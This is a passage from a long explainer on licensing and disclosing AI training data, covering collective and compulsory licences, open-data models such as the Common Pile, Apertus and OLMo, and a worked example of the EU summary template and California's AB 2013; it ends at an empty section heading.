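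Most of the known prices are for whole archives and come from press reports. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Prices for single books are rare, but in November 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per title for a three-year licence to an AI company, and kept another $2,500 for itself.

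HarperCollins asked its authors first. Reddit's users had already granted the site a broad licence to their posts, so Reddit could sell access without asking them or sharing the money. According to a 2024 news item on an NYU website, two major academic publishers also sold technology companies access to research papers for AI training without consulting the authors.

Many smaller rights holders can't get direct deals, as Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying of published text in the UK, told a parliamentary committee. Jurcys and Fenwick suggest that AI agents could one day negotiate for individual creators, which would make small deals cheaper. But they warn that the agents might collude or fail to coordinate. An agent would also need to find out which developers wanted the creator's work or had already used it.

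### Collective licences

A collecting society solves the problem of small deals by licensing many people's works together and dividing the income among them. Radio stations have long paid songwriters this way. The first collective licences for AI training are recent. Wolters Kluwer mentions one from the Swedish music society STIM in September 2025. Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* mentions the US Copyright Clearance Center's AI Systems Training License.

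In the UK, three organisations are building a scheme to license text to AI companies. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) recruits publishers, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells the licence, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents writers. According to *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026), publishers opt in and supply the content they want to include, CLA puts it in an online store, and AI companies pay for access. They can use the content for training or to ground answers in current sources. Tom West, the head of PLS, thinks the scheme will be most useful for niche content, which an AI company would otherwise have to gather from many owners.

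The store also helps with provenance, since the content comes from the publisher instead of a crawl. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* also offers developers an indemnity against third-party infringement claims. It lists no prices, so companies have to enquire.

More than 250 UK publishers have joined the collective licensing scheme, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. CLA had only begun early talks with AI companies when PLS started recruiting publishers in March 2026. Demand for the licence may depend on the law, since a developer that trains outside the UK may not think it needs a British licence.

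The law firm Wiggin says the revenue goes back to publishers, and ALCS's involvement should give authors a share. Individual payments will probably be modest. In 2024 ALCS paid its members about £44 million for all kinds of copying. It had more than 120,000 members, so the average was under £370 per member.

Voluntary schemes also cover only people who join. Wolters Kluwer points out that independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to join, which leaves the licensed catalogue incomplete. A developer that buys the licence may still be using millions of works by people outside the scheme.

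RSL's founders want to run a similar organisation for websites. The trade publication Digiday reported that they expect to charge AI companies a percentage of revenue, with a minimum payment, and keep a cut. Other collective schemes pay for content used in AI answers. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of a scheme in which payments depend on how much content an AI product uses and whether it cites the publisher, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026). Such payments are much easier to calculate for retrieval than for training, because fetching an article leaves a log entry and a model's weights contain no such record.

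### Compulsory payment

India's government has considered replacing permission with payment. A committee it set up in April 2025 proposed what the European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) calls a mandatory blanket licence. Developers could train on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access, and the owners couldn't refuse. Once a developer sold its product, it would pay a fixed percentage of its worldwide revenue to a new central body, which would distribute the money to creators whether or not they belonged to a copyright society. The developer would also have to submit a form detailing its datasets.

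The plan would reach people whom voluntary schemes miss, and start-ups would pay nothing until they earned money. But a novelist who objects to AI training at any price could not refuse. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) criticises the idea that one body could set the right price for everyone. The institution also doubts that the money would reach creators, citing an Indian labour welfare fund in which ₹5,200 crore (52 billion rupees) had piled up without being paid out.

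In the EU, a compulsory licence would have to pass the three-step test for copyright exceptions. Wolters Kluwer argues that a licence narrow enough to pass would probably be too narrow to give developers legal certainty. If the licence covered only copying for training, for instance, a developer could still face a claim when its model reproduced a passage. A licence that also covered the model's answers could let those answers compete with the original works, which would make the test harder to pass.

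### Dividing a licence fee

Every collective scheme needs a rule for dividing its income. Suppose a developer pays £10,000 for a licence covering three contributors. A novelist supplies one novel of 120,000 tokens, the blogger supplies 39 recipes totalling 20,000 tokens, and a magazine for heating engineers supplies 60 articles totalling 60,000 tokens. The developer trains on the novel and the recipes once and on the magazine four times. Tests suggest that 20% of the model's improvement came from the novel, 25% from the recipes and 55% from the magazine, perhaps because few other documents explain boiler repair.

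| Rule | Novelist | Blogger | Magazine | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per work | £100 | £3,900 | £6,000 | Works used and their owners |
| Per token | £6,000 | £1,000 | £3,000 | The same, plus the length of each work after filtering |
| Per token, counting repeats | £3,158 | £526 | £6,316 | The same, plus how often the developer trained on each work |
| By estimated influence | £2,000 | £2,500 | £5,500 | The texts, saved versions of the model, the test questions and the method |

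Paying per work is the simplest rule, but a novel would earn the same as a recipe, and a blogger could earn more by splitting each post in two. Paying per token rewards length, and the scheme would have to choose one tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, because different tokenisers give different counts for the same text.

Counting repeats reflects the developer's use more closely, but the counts would reveal its mixture proportions. The developer could report them to the collecting society in confidence, but two contributors who compared their payments per token could infer whose text it had repeated more.

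Influence sounds like the fairest basis because it rewards usefulness. The direct way to measure it is to train the model again without the novel and see how much worse it performs, which is far too expensive to do for every work. Researchers therefore estimate the result with influence functions. For a training document *z* and a test answer *q*, the estimate is

influence(*z*, *q*) ≈ ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

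Here *L* is the model's prediction error, ∇*L* shows how that error changes with each weight, and *H* describes the curvature of the error over the whole training set. A document gets a high score if the weight changes that help the model predict the document also help it predict the answer. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation of this method on models with up to 52 billion weights.

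The scores depend on the test questions. If the questions were all about fiction, the novelist would get most of the money. Duplicates cause another problem. Suppose two blogs have the same recipe, and a model that learns from either one answers ten more questions correctly. Removing one blog changes nothing because the other remains, so each seems to have no influence. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging the value each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Each blog comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets credit for five questions. With thousands of contributors, there are too many orders to calculate, so the Shapley value also has to be estimated.

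A contributor can check a payment per work with a short statement from the developer, but could hardly check an influence score without an expert who had access to the model. A mixed rule, such as a small payment per work plus a capped amount per token, may therefore be more practical for training licences.

### Whether licensing makes disclosure unnecessary

The people who wrote a publisher's archive may know nothing about the contract that licenses it to an AI developer, and a freelancer can't ask for a share of a fee she hasn't heard of. West told Tobitt that many deals happen under non-disclosure agreements, and Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* also describes deals between publishers and major AI companies as confidential. A developer might argue that once it has paid for its data, nobody needs to know what the data was. This is most convincing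 for a publisher that negotiated its own contract and knows what it sold.

Even publishers who have sold licences want more disclosure. The Guardian and the owner of The Sun both have agreements with OpenAI. Tobitt (2026), in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*, reports that leaders of the two newspapers were among the news executives and editors who asked the prime minister in October 2026 to back an AI transparency bill. A contract with one developer doesn't show what others are taking, or whether a developer that paid only for retrieval has also used the articles for training.

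Publishers are trying to get some of this information by contract. In February 2026, the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, Sky News and The Telegraph founded SPUR, a coalition seeking common standards for AI licences, and The New York Times has since joined (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). SPUR has introduced a standard for reporting how AI agents use and cite publishers' content (Entangled Text, 2026, *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights*). The reports would go to publishers with contracts, so they wouldn't help the blogger.

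A compulsory licence comes closest to making disclosure unnecessary. If everyone receives money and nobody can refuse, it matters less whose work the developer used. The central body could pay people without any record of use. India's working group suggested weighting payments by factors such as web traffic and a publisher's reputation, according to an article on LexisNexis. But an excellent chemistry forum with few visitors would earn very little, even if a developer had trained on it repeatedly. The Indian plan still includes a disclosure form, and the European Parliament also wants both licensing and disclosure. Its March 2026 resolution asks for a rule that courts presume infringement when a developer hasn't met its transparency duties, unless the developer proves otherwise.

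A developer can reasonably keep the price of a licence secret, but most of the other terms reveal much less about its bargaining position. The developer could name the archive, give the dates of the agreement, and state whether it covers training or only retrieval. The publisher could tell its writers whether they get a share. The freelancer would then know whom to ask for her money, even if she had to ask her publisher the amount.

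## Training only on data that can be published

A publisher may let a developer train on its archive but forbid it to publish the text. If good models depended on such material, a rule that all training data must be public would make models much worse. OpenAI argued to a House of Lords committee, in evidence that became public in January 2024, that nobody could train the leading models of the day without copyrighted material.

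That argument is more about permission than disclosure. Training only on data the developer can publish might make a model less capable, whereas naming the sources of a finished model can't. Several research groups have tried training this way. The strictest use only text that is openly licensed or out of copyright. Others use and publish ordinary web pages, sometimes after removing sites that have opted out.

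### Openly licensed text

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe 7.6 terabytes of mostly English text they gathered from 30 sources. They accepted a work only if it was in the public domain or its owner had let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. The sources include US government documents, patents, books published before 1929, Wikipedia, open-access papers, code, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

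Web pages were harder to clear. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices, but such a notice may cover only one photograph on the page, so the team checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything. The plum cake post would have been excluded because its licence forbids commercial use.

The Common Pile's developers tested it by training identical small models, with 1.7 billion weights each, on 28 billion tokens from each of seven datasets. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three other openly licensed datasets in every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl with no licence check, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model beat it on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and ARC, but was clearly worse on tests of everyday common sense. One of these, HellaSwag, rewards knowledge found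 in personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies, and the Common Pile contains little of that kind of text.

The team also trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. The fair comparison is with models of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The Comma model trained on 1 trillion tokens beat Llama 1 and similar models on more than half of the tests, and the 2-trillion-token version was roughly level with Llama 2 and an early OLMo model. But those models dated from 2023 and 2024, and Alibaba's newer Qwen3 8B did better than Comma on most tests.

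Qwen3 8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. By that estimate, Qwen3 8B used about 40 times as much compute as the smaller Comma run. More computers alone wouldn't close that gap, because there isn't enough openly licensed text. To reach 2 trillion tokens, the team repeated some sources up to 16 times, and each repeat tends to help less than the one before.

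Others have since used the same data. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion weights trained on 169.5 billion tokens of the Common Pile. The paper reports that TinyComma was the best open model of its size on a set of language tasks.

Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, takes up about as much disk space as the Common Pile but covers more languages and has much less English. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at 2 trillion tokens. Pleias used it to train models with 350 million and 1.2 billion weights, which *Common Corpus* (2025) compares with others on XStoryCloze, a test of picking the right ending for a short story. In English, the larger Pleias model scored 61.7%, against 70.4% for an OLMo model and 69.8% for Google's Gemma 3, both with about a billion weights. It beat OLMo in 10 of the 12 other languages, but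 this means little because it never reached 56% in any of them, and guessing would score 50%. Gemma beat it in all 12.

Tests on very small models can also mislead. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained models of several sizes on nine datasets, using the same recipe. MixtureVitae, a permissively licensed dataset, ranked near the bottom at 130 million weights but was in the leading group at 1.7 billion. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports that its lead over other permissive datasets grows with model size. However, much of MixtureVitae is synthetic. Kandpal's team left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it is unclear whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed work can be openly licensed.

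### Web text without the opted-out sites

Apertus is a family of models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Its first version, released in September 2025, came in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. That is far more text than anyone has found under open licences, and most of it came from web crawls. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, explain how they applied opt-outs to old copies of web pages:

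1. They ranked the domains in two public datasets by the amount of text each supplied, and took the top million English and top million non-English ones.
2. They downloaded each site's robots.txt file as it stood in January 2025.
3. If the file blocked AI crawlers, they removed the blocked content from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.
4. If they couldn't get a file, they kept the text.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages. It also partly solves the problem of archived copies, because if a popular food blog blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team removed its posts from 2019 too. But a blog outside the top million sites would presumably have stayed in, as would one that had gone offline. Copies on other websites stayed in unless those sites had also opted out.

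The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in most of the text. To make the model less likely to learn and copy long passages word for word, they used a method called Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens when it corrects the model. They tested it by planting extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data up to 128 times, and found that the model didn't reproduce them.

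Apertus 1.5 followed in October 2026, with image and audio input. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) link to a public list of every dataset, with its version and licence. They again removed sites that had opted out since the original crawl. This removed about 2% of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Keeping only the sites in their robots.txt database would have removed 96%, so for nearly all the pages they kept, they had no robots.txt file to check for the owner's objection.

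The new version also started from the old version's weights. If a site opted out in June 2025, the team could exclude it from the new training data, but the model had already learned from it.

### OLMo and the other open-data models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes even more about its OLMo models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released both the 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text they chose from and the mix of about 6 trillion they used for pretraining. Anyone can therefore work out the proportions of the mix, which is information that closed developers have good reason to keep secret about their own models. They also released the data for the later stages of training.

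Their best model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen 3 32B is the natural comparison because it has the same number of weights, but its training data is secret. Olmo scored higher on MATH, a mathematics test (96.2 against 95.4), and on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 against 70.9). It was behind on general knowledge (86.4 against 88.8 on MMLU) and further behind on graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3). It trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen. At least at this size, a developer can publish its training data and still get close to a good model whose data is secret.

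Xu and colleagues compared newer models with their reasoning modes turned off. Global-MMLU is a version of MMLU in many languages.

| Model | Training data | MMLU | MATH-500 | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Published | 76.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Published | 80.1 | 79.6 | 65.0 |
| K2-V2 70B | Published | 88.1 | 85.8 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Secret | 87.6 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
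| Qwen3.5 27B | Secret | 89.5 | 89.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Secret | 90.5 | 96.4 | 84.7 |

K2-V2, from the research group LLM360, matches or beats Meta's Llama 3.3 on all three tests. The newest closed models do even better with fewer than half as many weights.

Open-data models still depend partly on closed-data ones. For part of the 70B model's later training, the Apertus team collected answers from 24 other models and had a Qwen model score them. They published the answers and scores, but nobody outside Alibaba knows what Qwen was trained on. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) calls such models opaque components.

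Even datasets that avoid the best-known closed models can have this problem. *Multi-SFT* (2026), a collection of about 500,000 instructions and answers in five languages, excludes text from models such as GPT-4 but allows text from models with downloadable weights. Compared with models trained on the original English datasets, which include output from closed services, models trained on the new collection did about as well in English and better in other languages. Since the new collection also added those languages, the test doesn't show that changing the source helped.

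### Whether the contributors agreed

Publishing a dataset lets people find their work in it, but doesn't show that they agreed to have it used for training. Someone who answered a programming question on Stack Exchange in 2012 accepted a licence that lets others reuse the answer, but almost certainly wasn't thinking of language models. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call openly licensed data only a first step towards ethical datasets. Many open licences also require credit. A dataset can credit authors by listing them, but researchers still can't reliably trace a model's answer to the people whose work influenced it.

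The evidence of agreement is weaker for Apertus. Its makers describe their data as permissively licensed, but the licences on web datasets such as FineWeb cover only the collection, not the pages in it. In most cases, the team knows only that the site's owner hadn't blocked AI crawlers.

Licences can also be wrong. Someone may upload a copyrighted book and label it as free to use, which Kandpal's team call licence laundering. They rejected several sources for this reason, including OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic papers that has unreliable licence information. Common Corpus uses OpenAlex and doesn't keep a licence record for every document. But the Common Pile probably contains mistakes too, as Kandpal's team admit. For example, a public-domain government report may quote a novel that is still in copyright. Owners may also have changed their licences since the team collected the data in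 late 2024.

### What honouring opt-outs costs

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far. It compared pairs of 1.5-billion-weight models that differed only in whether their training data included opted-out sites. The data came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, and removing the opted-out sites took out 8% of the tokens.

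After training on 100 billion tokens, the model without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8% on ten general tests and the model with them averaged 42.5%, so there was no real difference. The team then removed 1,158 news publishers from the training data as well, and the average was 42.6%. But models trained on the smaller datasets were somewhat worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to fool them.

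In a second experiment, they took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out sites and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the opted-out sites on one subject.

| Subject | Test | Sites left out | Sites restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Questions on Reuters articles | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | Biomedical research questions | 61.4 | 63.0 |
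| Medicine | Public health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | School and college science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Only medicine showed a consistent loss. Differences of about a point can be noise, and the medical loss was not much larger. But it was clearer than in a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, which suggests that the loss from using only publishable data could grow with more training.

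Many news publishers' articles were still in the data because other sites had republished them, so the experiment doesn't show that the publishers' work is worthless for training. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of about 50 tokens with New York Times pages. After the team removed the opted-out sites, 0.267% still did. Opt-outs may do developers so little harm partly because they remove so few of the copies.

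A Norwegian study had better access to publishers' material. The National Library of Norway has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers, and rights holders agreed to let researchers train models on them. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding books and newspapers to the training data tended to improve Norwegian models, although fiction seemed to make them worse. Publishers' archives may matter more in languages with less text online.

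Extrapolating from results at 1.5 billion weights is also risky. Small experiments use only a fraction of the available text, so a developer can replace a missing page with another, but a company that has already used most of the good text can't. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies training with plenty of compute and scarce data, cites anecdotal evidence that larger training runs benefit from looser filters. If so, the same opt-outs would reduce the performance of a frontier developer's model more than that of a small one.

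### Why the strongest models are still ahead

Compute is probably a large part of the answer. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 Think 32B would cost $2.75 million at market prices, not counting the research behind it. The Apertus team halved the extra training they had planned for their 70B model to free computers for their next project. Ai2 now has more resources. Its *Open by design* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million for open models. In October 2026 Ai2 also released software for training larger models.

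Performance also depends on training methods, as a comparison of two open-data models shows. By the rule of thumb above, the first Apertus 70B took about six times as much compute to pretrain as Olmo 3 32B. But it scored only 36.2 on MATH, while Olmo 3.1 Think, which had much more training in reasoning, scored 96.2. Opt-outs can't explain most of that difference, because Apertus 1.5 kept the same opt-out policy and the 70B model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 34.4 to 64.0 after changes to both the data and the training methods. Closed developers can read how Ai2 trains its models while keeping their own methods secret.

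The remaining cause is data that outsiders cannot get, such as users' conversations, licensed archives and problems written by hired experts. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that high-quality proprietary data improves models, and expect its owners will rarely let developers publish it. Some open developers therefore publish most of their data and keep the rest private. Another option is to train part of a model where the private data is stored and share only that part. Ai2 reports that a Danish project is building on Ai2's FlexOlmo system to do this with sensitive data.

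Nobody knows how much of the gap comes from each cause. The open-data models here have at most 70 billion weights, and their makers mostly compared them with downloadable models, not with the strongest closed ones. The results show that publishable data can produce a capable model, but not that it can produce a frontier one. A leading developer could learn much more by using its own methods to train two medium-sized models, one on all its data and one on only the data it could publish, but none seems to have released such a test.

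## Writing a public summary under EU and California law

A developer that won't publish its training data still has to describe it. In the EU it fills in a template from the European Commission, and in California it writes its own document on twelve topics. Suppose a large company called Larkspur trains a text-only model on 5 trillion tokens and releases it in March 2026. After cleaning, its data consists of:

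| Material | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl pages from a public dataset | 3,700 |
| Code from a public dataset | 200 |
| A public copy of Wikipedia | 60 |
| A public collection of books | 40 |
| Larkspur's own crawl of a million web domains | 500 |
| Pages that an unreleased Larkspur model rewrote or translated | 400 |
| Conversations with users of Larkspur's chatbot | 40 |
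| Health forums, bought from a data broker | 30 |
| A licensed newspaper archive | 20 |
| Old books that Larkspur scanned | 9 |
| Annotators' ratings and sample answers | 1 |

The novelist's book is in the public collection of books. The plum cake blog and the little-known chemistry forum are in Larkspur's crawl, and the woman's post about her illness came from the broker.

### Who has to publish, and when

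Every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has to publish a summary, even if it gives the model away under an open-source licence. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the dates:

- For a model released since 2 August 2025, the summary is due by the day of release.
- For an older model, it is due by 2 August 2027. If the provider can't find some of the information, or finding it would be a disproportionate burden, it must say what is missing and why.
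- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

Larkspur must post the summary on its website and wherever else it distributes the model. If it trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. If another company modifies Larkspur's model enough to become a provider itself, that company reports only the data it added.

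California's AB 2013 goes back further, covering generative AI released since 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. The developer must post documentation before each new release or substantial modification.

### Filling in the EU template

The template covers every stage of training. It leaves out articles that a chatbot fetches to answer a question, unless the developer also trains the model on them.

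Larkspur starts with its name, the model's version, its release date in the EU and any existing model it built on. It then ticks a size range for each type of data. For text, the options are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Larkspur ticks the middle box, and so would a company with a thousandth as much data. The boundaries for images are 1 million and 1 billion, and those for audio and video are 10,000 and 1 million hours. Larkspur also describes the kinds of text and the languages, and gives the month it last collected data.

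Larkspur has to name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that supplies more than 3% of the material of its type that Larkspur took from public datasets. Larkspur took 4,000 billion tokens of text from public datasets, so the threshold for text is 120 billion. The web pages and the code are above it. Larkspur can describe the other two datasets in general terms, perhaps as "an encyclopedia and a collection of books, some under copyright". Whether a developer has to name a dataset therefore depends on how much other public data it used. If Larkspur had used only 1,000 billion tokens of Common Crawl pages, the same collection of books would be just over 3% of the total, and Larkspur would have to name it.

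For the newspaper archive, Larkspur ticks one box to show it has licensed some data and another to show the data is text. It doesn't have to name the newspaper. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the licences they signed. The newspaper's owner does know about this one, but a freelancer who wrote for the paper often doesn't.

Larkspur must name the dataset it bought from the broker only if the dataset is publicly known. Otherwise it describes the content in general terms and indicates, for example, that the dataset includes personal data.

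The template requires the most detail about Larkspur's own crawl. Larkspur names its crawler, explains the crawler's purpose and how it treats paywalls and robots.txt, gives the months of collection, and describes the kinds of website it crawled. It also lists the top 10% of the domains it used, ranked by how much content it scraped from each. If it used a million domains, it would list 100,000, and it could publish the list as a downloadable file. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up with the same crawl would have to list only 1,000.

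Suppose the smallest domain on Larkspur's list supplied 600,000 tokens. The list would then include the chemistry forum, which supplied 3 million, but not the plum cake blog, which supplied 20,000. Only the main part of each address counts, as in "example.com". If the blog were one of thousands on a shared hosting platform, the list might include the platform but could not show which blogs Larkspur had used. Read literally, the rule would also shorten every British address that ends in .co.uk to "co.uk", which the Commission can't have intended.

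For user data, Larkspur states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and describes those products. For synthetic data, it names any model on the market that generated the text. If it used an unreleased model, it may also have to describe that model's training data. The Commission added this so that a developer couldn't avoid disclosing a source by training one model on it and a second model on the first one's output. But no field requires Larkspur to identify the pages its model rewrote, so the blogger wouldn't learn about the German version of her recipe.

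The scanned books and the annotators' work belong under "other sources", where a short description is enough. Larkspur doesn't have to disclose what the annotators earned or name the vendors that hired them.

Finally, Larkspur explains which opt-out methods it honoured and, where applicable, which ones the makers of the datasets it obtained honoured. The template is therefore somewhat broader here than the Code of Practice's promise on robots.txt. Larkspur also describes in general terms how it kept illegal material, such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist content and pirated works, out of its training data.

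### What the Commission let providers keep secret

The AI Act's introduction says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission took this to mean that providers should give specifics only where people need them to use their rights. It therefore doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, and nobody can work out the mix from the size ranges, because these combine all sources. This protects the information that developers have the best reasons to keep secret.

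The exemption for licensed data is harder to justify, since a provider could name an archive without revealing the price. The Commission could have required providers to name licences that were already public, as it did for datasets from brokers.

For websites that aren't on the list, the Commission recommends that providers answer rights holders who ask whether they scraped and trained on protected content from a particular domain. The blogger could ask about her recipes, but Larkspur would be free not to reply.

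### Filling in California's twelve items

AB 2013 has no official form, so Larkspur chooses the layout and length, but the law lists what the document must include. The left-hand column below follows the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), and the right-hand column shows the kind of brief answer a cautious company might give.

| Item | Larkspur's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public datasets, our own crawler, publishers, data vendors, users and contractors |
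| 2. How the datasets further the system's purpose | They help the model to understand and write text |
| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | 1 to 10 billion documents |
| 4. Types of data points | Web pages, books, code, conversations and ratings |
| 5. Whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain | Some material is protected |
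| 6. Whether the developer purchased or licensed them | Some of them |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Yes |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why | Yes, to remove duplicates and low-quality text |
| 10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues | 2013 to February 2026, continuing |
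| 11. When the developer first used them | May 2025 |
| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes |

It is unclear whether such short answers are enough, and xAI has argued in its lawsuit that the law is too vague to obey. Item 1 is the most important for contributors. Larkspur could answer it by naming every dataset and publisher, or by giving a list of categories like the one above.

AB 2013 borrows its definition of personal information from California's main privacy law, which excludes some information that people have lawfully made public themselves. A developer might therefore argue that a post on an open health forum doesn't count as personal information.

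The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft in US airspace, and systems developed for national security or defence and available only to a federal body. It also doesn't cover systems that a company makes only for its affiliates or for a hospital's medical staff, since neither group counts as members of the public.

California requires a few things that the EU doesn't, such as the date when the developer first used the data. It also counts testing and validation as training, so the document should cover the data Larkspur used to test the model. But California's law has no equivalent of the EU's list of web domains.

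### Who would find themselves named

Larkspur's California document would name nobody. Its EU summary would be useful to some contributors and nearly useless to others:

| Contributor | Where the work is | What the EU summary shows |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer | The public code dataset | The dataset's name and a link |
| A member of the chemistry forum | Larkspur's crawl | The forum's domain |
| The plum cake blogger | Larkspur's crawl | That Larkspur crawled personal blogs |
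| The novelist | The public collection of books | That Larkspur used a collection of books |
| A freelance journalist | The newspaper archive | That Larkspur licensed some text |
| The woman on the health forum | The broker's dataset | That a private dataset included personal data |
| A chatbot user | Saved conversations | That Larkspur trained on its chatbot's conversations |
| An annotator | Ratings and sample answers | That people rated answers |

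The programmer does best, because she can download the dataset and search it for her code. If the blogger's recipes are also in the public Common Crawl dataset, she can look for them there. The chemists learn that Larkspur scraped their forum, but not which posts it used.

Both documents contain mostly level 1 disclosure in the scheme of Shen and colleagues, but the list of domains goes a little further. Owners of large websites can use it like a membership search, although a site's absence doesn't prove it wasn't used, since it may have been too small to list.

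This favours contributors with a lot of text in one place. In a typical crawl, a small share of the domains supplies most of the text, so Larkspur's list might account for 85% of the tokens and still omit 900,000 sites. A researcher can learn a good deal about the crawl from the list, but someone who runs a small website will usually learn nothing from it.

The list also settles the conflict over public sources that rivals haven't noticed, but the outcome depends on the company's size. Larkspur has to reveal the chemistry forum to everyone, including its competitors, who could find it among the 100,000 names by removing every domain that Common Crawl already covers well. A start-up that had found the forum probably wouldn't have to name it, and the chemists might never know their forum had been used.

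### How California's requirements weakened

Earlier versions of AB 2013 were more demanding than the final law. Assembly member Jacqui Irwin introduced the bill on 31 January 2024. The first version, reproduced in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), required "a description of each dataset", including its owner, when the data was collected, and whether the developer had bought or licensed it. Irwin added more requirements in April. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 30 April, called the bill's demands "modest" and still referred to each dataset.

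Two days later the bill required only "a high-level summary of the datasets", as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024) show. Amendments in June and August weakened other parts:

| Subject | April 2024 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | A description of each one | A high-level summary of all of them |
| Size | The number of data points | General ranges allowed |
| Contents | A definition of each category, with sample values | A description of the types of data points |
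| Cleaning | A description | Whether it happened, and why |
| Merged datasets | The same information about each original dataset | No requirement |
| Dates of use | First and last | First only |

The change from "each dataset" to "the datasets" probably hurt contributors the most. Under the April version, Larkspur would have had to state separately whether the collection of books included copyrighted works and whether it had licensed them. The novelist could then have seen that Larkspur had used copyrighted books without buying or licensing them. Under the final law, Larkspur can answer these questions once for all its data.

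The rule on merged datasets would have helped with repackaged collections. If the book collection combined a library's scans with a pirated set, the April version would have required Larkspur to describe both. That could have been a lot of work, since the collection's makers might not have kept the information needed to describe them.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) quotes a coalition including TechNet, a technology trade group, that wanted the law to be even narrower and cover only high-risk AI. The legislature limited it to generative AI instead. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, warned that disclosure could reveal business strategies. It also complained that the phrase "not be limited to" made the requirements unclear, but those words remain in the law.

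One of the August amendments was less favourable to developers. The June version let them describe systems from before 2025 using only information that was reasonably available, and explain how they had searched for the rest. The final law dropped this allowance, although it doesn't cover systems released before 2022. A developer that has lost its records from 2023 can explain the gap in its EU summary, but AB 2013 has no provision for missing records.

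The bill passed the Assembly by 56 votes to 8 in May. In August the Senate approved it 38 to 0, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes 75 to 0. Irwin had presented it mainly as a way to build consumers' confidence in AI, which may be why the law does little for someone with a question about one book. Some supporters had hoped for more, including the California Labor Federation, which argued that people needed the information to understand whether developers had trained on their personal details.

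### Objections to the EU template

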